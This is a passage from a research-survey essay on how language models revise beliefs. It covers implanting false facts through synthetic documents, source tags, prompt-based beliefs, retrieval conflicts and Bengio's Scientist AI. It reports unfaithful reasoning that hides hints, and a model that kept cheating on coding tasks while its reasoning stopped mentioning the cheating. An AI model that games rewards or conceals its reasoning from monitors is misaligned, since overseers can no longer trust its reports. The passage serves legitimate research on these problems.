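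For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new linear probes to distinguish true statements of all kinds from false ones, each time leaving one topic out and testing on it. The probes identified every subtle and every egregious claim as false. They could not distinguish the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge for any of the claims about events after the training data ended, or for three of the five about earlier events.

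A probe that flags an implanted claim as false may be detecting something other than disbelief. The generated documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and one probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seemed. Slocum and colleagues also found that trained models could sometimes name the implanted topic when asked what false information they had recently learned. But the models named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned, so the topic was prominent in the model but not marked as false.

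The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of how deep the belief became. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was less predictive. This somewhat resembles AGM's entrenchment ordering, since firmly held beliefs are harder to displace, but nobody chose the ordering and more training can overcome it. For one egregious claim, training on 40,000 different documents produced a belief rate of 80%, while repeating 2,000 documents for the same total amount of training produced a rate of 50%.

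These results look much better than those of Hase and colleagues, whose edits almost never changed the answers about related facts. The difference may arise because the documents describe many of the consequences, so the network need not infer them all. Model size may also contribute, since Llama 3.3 70B is about 800 times the size of the model that Hase and colleagues edited. The size of the weight change is a less likely reason, because Hase and colleagues used a rank-one addition, and Slocum and colleagues also got strong belief from rank-one additions after ten passes through the documents. How much a network works out by itself remains unclear, because the universe context includes implications of the claim, and some test questions may have resembled statements in the documents.

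### Does it matter who says so?

Slocum and colleagues found that a network came to believe claims about equally whether its training documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. They had Claude produce each version by revising the same set of documents. A careful reader, by contrast, would believe a claim about the tower more readily from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous post. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but that revision also made the documents more generic.

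Hase and colleagues cited evidence that models can learn to favour reliable sources. That evidence comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), which investigates when a model *internalises* a statement, meaning that it treats it as true when answering related questions.

They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. The tags that stood for the two sources were random strings:

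| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: definition | "xyz" is Cleopatra | "abc" is Socrates |
| First stage: questions and answers | What did "xyz" do? Queen. | The answers about "abc" are not true of Socrates. |
| Second stage: definitions only | "bgn" is Darwin | "qwe" is Curie |

In the second stage, all the definitions were correct, and no questions rewarded the model for preferring either tag. The model still later answered questions about "bgn" better than those about "qwe". The difference was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size.

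The learned trust could also be too strong. When the tags were right about 95% of the time in the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag had more influence than those with the unreliable tag, even when the training answers contradicted the former and supported the latter. Puzzlingly, on a direct test of who an alias referred to, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one.

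The model did not seem to store the source. When each definition gave the tag before the alias, a linear probe could not recover from the model's activations which tag had accompanied an alias, or even whether the alias had been defined. The probe succeeded when the alias came first. So a statement's source can affect how much a network learns from it without leaving an easily readable label. Cyc, by contrast, stores the source, and a person or a rule has to decide how much weight to give it.

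The two sets of results are compatible. In the tag experiments, a tag predicted whether a definition would help with other training examples, so gradient descent could lower the training loss by treating the two tags differently. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the famous and invented institutions all made the same claim, and nothing in the training text showed that any of them were wrong. The amounts of text also differ. If 40,000 documents are enough to implant a claim regardless of its source, a modest preference for good sources might not be detectable.

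But Slocum and colleagues used models already trained on a great deal of text from sources of varying reliability. If this training had taught the models a strong preference for reputable institutions, one might expect the results to show at least a trace of it. Neither study tested the most informative case, in which two sources with different records of accuracy disagree about the same fact and appear equally often.

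### Documents that say they are fiction

A label can be much more explicit than a famous name. Penman tested documents with a statement at the beginning and end that their contents were untrue. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two further sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from different fields. The table shows how often the trained model treated the content as false:

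| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a disclaimer | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with a disclaimer | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without a disclaimer, trained through "Goggles" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The disclaimers had almost no effect, although language models easily understand such statements in a prompt. Penman suggests that the disclaimer may have too few tokens compared with the document. A related explanation is that the training loss measures only how well the network predicts the text. To predict a document about Sheeran's victory, the network has to learn to associate Sheeran with the gold medal, whether or not the document opens with a warning. It could also learn to apply the warning when someone later asks about the race, but predicting the document does not require this.

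*Goggles*, the method in the last row, puts the label into the weight changes. It is a set of small networks that add a correction to each gradient during training:

```
gradient used  =  ordinary gradient from the document  +  correction from Goggles
```

To train the Goggles, Penman first had a copy of the model read the documents with a statement that they were fictional, and recorded its answers to questions about them. A second copy then trained on the documents through the Goggles, without the statement. Penman adjusted the Goggles until the second copy answered like the first. The Goggles then stayed fixed and worked on documents they had never processed.

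Another version described the documents as test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Models trained with this version named Redwood as the source almost every time they were asked whether the content was real, and never in response to neutral questions. This resembles a source field in a knowledge base, because the models stored where the claim came from and used that information when it was relevant.

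Each version of Goggles, however, gives every document the same status, works with only one model, and takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end processors to train. Someone must also sort the documents beforehand, which is the same labelling work that symbolic systems require. Penman tested only an 8-billion-weight model and found that the label did not take hold when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train the Goggles.

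### Believing whatever the prompt says

Document training produces a separate altered model for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its system prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put each claim in the tag before its documents. They trained the model to predict the documents but not the tag, then put a new claim in the tag and questioned the model.

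Their main measure, the *belief rate*, counts answers that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the prompt, even in the reasoning before the answer. On simple questions about unseen claims, it rose steadily with the number of claims in training:

| Claims in training | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

The count may be slightly too high. Elsewhere, Sutradhar and Roger report that about 54% of answers did not cite the prompt after training on 100 claims. The unseen claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public data sets, the rate of such answers was about 16% after 100 training claims and 60% after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, followed the tagged claim in about 90% of answers, but at most 20% of answers did so without citing the prompt.

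On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the 8-billion-weight model came close to models trained on documents about a single claim. It did worse when users argued with it. It also did poorly on claims about events after its training data ended, the kind of claim that Slocum and colleagues found easiest to implant. Because its earlier training data didn't cover these events, its answers tended to attribute the information to the prompt.

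Sutradhar and Roger scored those answers as failures because they wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. But "the prompt says so" correctly describes the claim's epistemic status. The original model almost always gave this source when it went along with a tagged claim, so the training removes an accurate attribution that the model could already supply.

The Jacobian lens, which reads likely words from a hidden state, offered evidence that did not depend on the model's answers. Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten, just after the model had read the tag:

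| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of such words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | that claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | a different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | false | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | true | 0.010 |

By this measure, the model trained on the tag treated a false claim no differently from a true one. But part of the change was general, since the count for other false statements in the system prompt without the tag was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. The tag-trained model kept asserting claims through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, but the lens count for a claim had almost no correlation with how often the model kept asserting it.

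Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further and matched single-claim training on some tests. However, the reward targeted nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures. They warn that this makes the rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. The lens was not part of the reward, so for this model it provides better evidence of belief than the answers do.

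Finally, they checked whether learning false claims had affected the model's sense of what exists, using a test by Nutter and colleagues (2026). The test asks whether something is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two words:

```
p(real)     =  P("real") / ( P("real") + P("fictional") )
separation  =  average p(real) for real things − average p(real) for invented things
```

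The invented things included a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, each paired with a real thing of the same kind:

| Model | p(real), real things | p(real), invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

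The models became more likely to accept invented things as real, and they still accepted real things. The effect was largest in the models that had each learned only one false claim, though those models still recognised famous fictional things such as Hogwarts quite well, with a separation of 0.925. So training a network on documents about the tower in Rome might also make it more likely to accept the Ondari River as real.

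## Keeping propositions outside the weights

Editing and further training both try to put a claim into the weights, where it can disturb knowledge that has nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. A developer can instead write the claim down as a sentence and have a model work with the sentence. Several designs do this, at different stages of a model's training and use:

| Design | What is explicit | Who assigns the status | What stays in the weights |
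|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the prompt | sentences in the conversation | the user, and then the model as it reads | background knowledge and the skill of revising |
| Written reasoning | the steps that the model writes | the model, in words such as "probably" | every influence that it did not write down |
| Retrieval | documents in a store | whoever maintains the store, and then the model | older knowledge about the same subjects |
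| Belief store | the model's answers and rules that link them | a constraint solver | the original answers, unchanged |
| Neurosymbolic cycle | rules extracted from a network | a person or a reasoning program | a retrained version of the rules |
| Scientist AI | labelled training records | a data pipeline for the records, the network for everything else | the probability of every unverified claim |

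### Revising a belief in the prompt

A prompt can hold a small knowledge base, but then the model has to do the revising. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 language models on this with a data set called Belief-R. They adapted it from an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne ran on people in 1989. With a name added, one item looks like this:

```
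First question:    If Anna has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
                   Anna has an essay to finish.
                   Expected answer: she will study late in the library.
```

Then add either    If the library stays open, she will study late there.
                   Expected answer: she may or may not.

or                 If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there.
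                   Expected answer: she will.
```

Most people take the sentence about opening hours as a further requirement, and the one about textbooks as a second possible reason. In a truth maintenance system, the further requirement would add "the library is open" to the in-list of the conclusion's justification. Nothing supports that node, so the conclusion would go OUT. The second reason would add another justification and leave the original one valid.

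Belief-R has 1,074 questions on which a model should change its answer and 670 on which it should keep it. Five people judged each set of premises, and Wilie and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed. Some of the results for large models were:

| Model | Should change | Should keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
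| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, told to plan before solving | 44.0% | 53.1% | 48.6% |

A program that answered the first question correctly and never changed its answer would average 50%, and the best of these models scored barely higher. Prompting the models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

However, Belief-R is a questionable test of logic. It asks what "necessarily" follows, and in ordinary deductive logic the conclusion that Anna will study late follows from the first two sentences regardless of what is added. Under AGM, the new sentence adds no information, because a belief set that contains "she will study late in the library" already contains "if the library stays open, she will study late there", which it implies. The models may have missed a hint that a person would notice, or they may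 have applied the rule they were given. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced all of them.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models against the AGM postulates using 2,400 artificial scenarios. It checks Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a condition called Preservation, and then the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All the models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning they usually accepted the new sentence and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. For example, a model would violate Preservation if learning that the tower was in Rome made it stop believing that the Louvre was in Paris.

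Over a series of revisions, the models wrongly kept information that a scenario had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models in the test, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated.

These results need some care, because *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as "minimal change", whereas AGM's Inclusion is weaker and sets no limit when the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs. Preservation also resembles Parikh's axiom about unrelated beliefs, which conflicts with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. If Preservation is as strong as Parikh's axiom, no reasoner could pass every possible test of both Preservation and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, though that would not excuse failures on a single revision.

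Neither test measures whether a model changes its credence by the right amount. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* examined this in two-player poker, where a program can calculate the correct probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B gave worthless hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). This is one model from 2024 in one game, but it shows that a model can respond to every piece of evidence without accounting for how strong it is.

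### Written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing adds its own sentences to the prompt, where a reader can check them and the model can use them in its next step. It is still unclear how much of the computation that produced the answer appears in the text.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint had evidently led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would think the model had worked out an answer that it had actually accepted from the hint.

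In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted bias. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and found that models sometimes argued plausibly for answering yes to both or no to both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning turned on.

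The same Claude model therefore looks unreliable on one measure and nearly perfect on the other. The pairs reveal unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction, while the planted hints reveal omissions even when each argument is coherent. The hints give a better estimate of how often the model omits awkward information when there is some to omit, though ordinary questions may seldom contain anything like these hints.

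Training can also make the record less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when its reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Sutradhar and Roger worried that rewarding a model for not mentioning its prompt could have a similar effect.

Doyle's program uses its justifications to decide what to withdraw, but with written reasoning, someone has to test whether a step affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in a written step might change the country in the answer, or the model might still answer "France" from what its weights contain.

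### Retrieval, and documents that contradict the weights

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program compares the user's question with a store of documents and puts the closest matches into the prompt, and the model answers from them. If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, an editor could replace the document that places it in Paris, and the model's next answer could be right without any further training.

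The correction is as local as a correction to a knowledge base, and it can likewise leave related claims unchanged. Another document may describe the tower as the most visited monument in France, and an ordinary document store has no justification linking the two documents, so someone has to find the second one as well. However, the editor can mark a document "withdrawn" and have the search program skip everything with that mark, which works whether or not the model interprets the label correctly.

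A document in the prompt may contradict what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this with more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. They altered the correct figure in a document and then gave models the document. When a model had answered correctly without the document, it still adopted the false figure more than 60% of the time. It did so less often when the false figure was further from the correct one, and more often when its confidence in its original answer was low.

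A sensible reader would follow roughly the same pattern, since an implausible figure is more likely to be a misprint. But it means that small errors are the most likely to get through. The model would probably reject a dose a hundred times too large and might accept one twice too large. The model could also reject a true document. If the tower really had moved, the true document would be the implausible one, and a model that relied on its weights would reject the editor's correction.

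Real searches often return documents that disagree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built sets of documents that mixed misinformation, irrelevant text and ambiguous names. A correct response had to give every valid answer and leave out the false ones. The best ordinary retrieval system they tried, based on Llama 3.3 70B, did this 32.6% of the time. They then gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate, and had another model combine the results. On a related test, this raised the score by up to 15.8 percentage points. Keeping the documents apart until the end stops a confidently stated falsehood in one from affecting how the model reads the others.

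Judging which source to trust is harder for these models than noticing a conflict. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that took opposite sides of disputed questions. The models favoured pages that closely matched the question's wording and largely ignored features people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. If the question were whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a page titled "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" would have an advantage over an encyclopedia entry on French architecture.

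Users can also supply false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned 179 exam questions in each of five languages into three false statements and one true statement per question. It placed these statements in prompts that varied in how much authority they carried and in whether they asked the model to verify the statement or to provide other information. According to the paper's subtitle, models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively". If a model only hedges, the user cannot tell whether it has accepted the claim.

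### A store for the model's own beliefs

The sentences in a store can also come from the model. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a system that collects a language model's answers and looks for contradictions among them. In the tower example, it would work like this:

1. *Collect.* The program asks the model yes-or-no questions and stores each answer with the model's confidence in it.
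2. *Check.* It compares the answers with a list of constraints, such as "whatever is in Paris is in France" and "nothing is in both France and Italy".
3. *Repair.* A constraint solver looks for the cheapest set of changes that removes the contradictions, where reversing an answer costs as much as the model's confidence in it.
4. *Feed back.* When the program asks a new question, it puts relevant stored beliefs into the prompt.

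Suppose the model gives these answers:

| Claim | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | yes | 0.9 |
| The tower is in France | yes | 0.8 |
| The tower is in Italy | yes | 0.6 |

Reversing the answer about Italy satisfies both constraints, with a penalty of 0.6. Keeping that answer would mean reversing the other two, with a penalty of 1.7. The solver therefore stores "the tower is not in Italy". If a user later asks what language the signs are in, the program adds that sentence to the question.

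In tests on facts about animals and plants, the repairs and the feedback made the system's answers more consistent and more accurate. The researchers had to supply the constraints themselves, a kind of work that Cyc's builders also did. Two years later, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that removes much of that work. REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would support or undermine each answer, then prompts it to label each one true or false. It uses the responses to build a network of beliefs and rules for the solver. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

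The flat accuracy is not surprising, because a solver can detect that two answers conflict but has only the model's confidence as evidence of which is wrong. If the model had been more confident about Italy than about Paris and France together, the solver would have placed the tower in Italy. The confidences work as an entrenchment ordering, which saves writing one by hand but leaves the ordering unchecked.

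None of this changes the weights, so the same model used without the store would still answer that the tower is in Italy. The store also covers only the questions that the program has asked, whereas the weights determine an answer to any question.

### Extracting rules and training them back in

Researchers in neurosymbolic computation have proposed a cycle that does put the corrections into the weights. A program extracts rules from a trained network, a person or a reasoning program revises them, and the revised rules set the starting weights for more training.

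Consider a single unit that judges whether a building is in Paris from three clues. It turns on if its weighted input plus its bias is at least 0:

```
                 Paris address    French signs    Paris guidebook    bias
after training        2.1             1.9               2.0           −3
after revision        2               0                 2             −3
```

In the first row, any two clues are enough, since together they contribute at least 3.9, but no single clue is enough. The unit therefore follows the rule "at least two of the three". A person who reads this rule may object that signs in Lyon are also in French, and replace the rule with "both a Paris address and an entry in a Paris guidebook". The second row encodes the new rule.

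Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier showed in 1990 that written rules can give a network a useful start. Their program, KBANN, built a network from a biological theory about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They trained the network on all but one of 106 examples and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every example. KBANN made 4 mistakes, compared with 8 for an ordinary network that started from random weights. Towell and Shavlik later extracted refined rules of the "at least two of these three conditions" kind from such trained networks.

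More training can erase this correction, as it can any rule built into the weights. If most buildings with French signs in the training data are in Paris, gradient descent will raise the middle weight above zero again. Someone would therefore have to extract and check the rule after each round of training.

Rules could be extracted from KBANN networks because their units started out as conditions in rules people had written. The units of a large language model don't start out with such meanings, so an extraction program would have to find which combinations of them correspond to a condition such as "Paris address" before it could state any rule about it. Probes and sparse autoencoders have only partly solved that problem.

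### Training text that separates facts from claims

Scientist AI attaches the status before training begins. It is a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research, and LawZero, the non-profit he created to develop it. The proposal's main purpose is safety. Bengio wants a system that has no goals of its own and predicts what will happen, including what people and other agents will do. He argues that a network trained to imitate human writing may pick up human aims along with human knowledge, so the design is meant to separate what people write from what is true.

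Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, calls the first step "truthification". A program rewrites every training text so that the result is true even if the original was not:

```
Factual form:          The Earth orbits the Sun.
Communication form:    A novelist wrote in 2026: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome."
```

The second record is true because the novelist did write the sentence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reserve the factual form for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. They put everything else, including claims in scientific papers, in the communication form with its source, place of publication and date. Requests and greetings also go there, since "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is true or false even though "Hello!" is neither.

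The network, which they call the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of one statement given another and all the training records. Their notation for the estimate and its target is:

```
Q(y | x)   ≈   P(y | x, training records)
```

The right-hand side is the credence that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have. Almost all ordinary text is in the communication form, so the Predictor might learn only who says what. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, the system include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. The system must then assign a probability to X for every such record, even though nobody labels X true or false.

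The tower shows how this could work. Let X be "the tower is in Paris", with a prior of 0.5. Suppose a guidebook says so with a probability of 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, while a novelist is equally likely to write "Rome" either way, with a probability of 0.01:

```
                        0.5 × 0.95 × 0.01
P(X | both)  =  ------------------------------------------  =  0.95
                0.5 × 0.95 × 0.01  +  0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01
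```

The novel has no effect, and neither would a hundred more like it. An ordinary language model trained on one guidebook and a hundred such novels would learn to predict "Rome". The Predictor has to learn for itself how reliable each kind of source is, using the source and date in each record.

Afterwards, a user can query "a novelist wrote that the tower is in Rome" to ask what people say, or "the tower is in Rome" to ask what the Predictor estimates to be true. A second network, the *Explainer*, can propose intermediate statements that bear on a question. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the answer is an average based on those probabilities. The intermediate statements therefore affect the answer by design, whereas ordinary written reasoning may not.

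### What the guarantee requires

Bengio and colleagues make two claims about the finished system. The first is that confident mistakes become rare with enough computing. They count a mistake as confident if, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the ideal reasoner's is below 0.9. They prove that the share of questions with such mistakes shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the ideal reasoner's as training goes on, and the conclusion follows from that assumption in a few lines. It is harder to show that real training would meet the assumption, and the paper supports this with informal arguments.

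The ideal reasoner can also be wrong if its prior is bad or the records are too few or misleading. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it reflects the evidence and is not chosen for its effects. In his talk, Bengio accepts that the system might know that something is true and still answer "unknown". A user could therefore rely on its confident answers but could not conclude anything from an "unknown".

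The second claim is about danger. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers, each one persuading a safety check that a dangerous step was safe. They prove this bound:

```
P(training produces a dangerous Predictor)   ≤   C × R
```

They group randomly initialised networks by their score on the training objective, and define R as the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes. They argue that without such a reward, nothing would steer training towards the dangerous networks, so C should be small.

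The paper describes the theorem as simple algebra once the limit on C is assumed, and says that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. To suggest how small R might be, it gives the example of a safety check for a mental-health chatbot that has to fail on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not depend on independence, and the figure is only an illustration, but it makes R look too small because errors tend to come in groups when a network's answers share weights. A network that had learned one false generalisation, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, would make the same error on thousands of turns.

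No experiment has yet tested the design as a whole. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must achieve but do not provide one, and they leave empirical tests to future work. These tests would check, for instance, whether the Predictor gives a factual statement the same probability in different wordings and languages, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X". They want to train the Predictor from scratch, but suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten text as a useful first comparison.

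The closest existing evidence is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source tags affected how much a network learned from a statement, but Penman's disclaimers, which resemble the communication form, had almost no effect. Penman's documents put no pressure on the network to judge the claim. The requirement to give "X is true" a probability is meant to add that pressure, so Penman's result is a reason to test the requirement but does not show that it would fail.

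### Who decides what is verified

Whoever designs the rewriting program must decide which records should get the factual form. A thermometer reading counts as a direct measurement, but the thermometer may be faulty. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet nearly everyone who believes it learned it from other people. They propose using the communication form whenever there is doubt and checking the data for suspicious records. The designer then doesn't have to settle disputed moral claims, because people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can agree that a certain author said it is.

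An audience member at Bengio's talk pointed out that an attacker who knew the rules could plant false text. Bengio replied that the records would list planted text as a statement published on a certain website on a certain date. That would limit the damage from a single lie, but it wouldn't help if the attacker got a falsehood into the factual form. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not ruled out attacks on the rewriting program itself.

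When fewer records use the factual form, the network has less direct evidence of what that form means, especially outside mathematics and measurement. It might come to treat "X is true" as "reputable sources would say X". The two agree on almost every record, much as the honest agent and the evaluation simulator agreed on every question in Friedl and colleagues' training set.

Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning of "X is true" because that meaning explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. If the tower is in Paris, that single fact explains guidebooks, train tickets, photographs and maps in many languages, whereas a theory about what people say would need a separate explanation for each. The argument works well for facts like this but is weaker for a mistake that thousands of authors copied from one textbook. "X is true" would also explain everything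 those authors wrote, and the network would have to work out from dates and sources that they had copied it. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meaning of such statements drifts. He had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out.

Revision would also be slow. An editor could correct one of the explicit records in seconds, but the Predictor's probabilities are in its weights, which it learns from a fixed set of records. A new or corrected record would not change those probabilities until the next training run. Until then, a user who knows that the tower has moved can include that in the question as the x in Q(y | x), but revision then depends on the prompt again.
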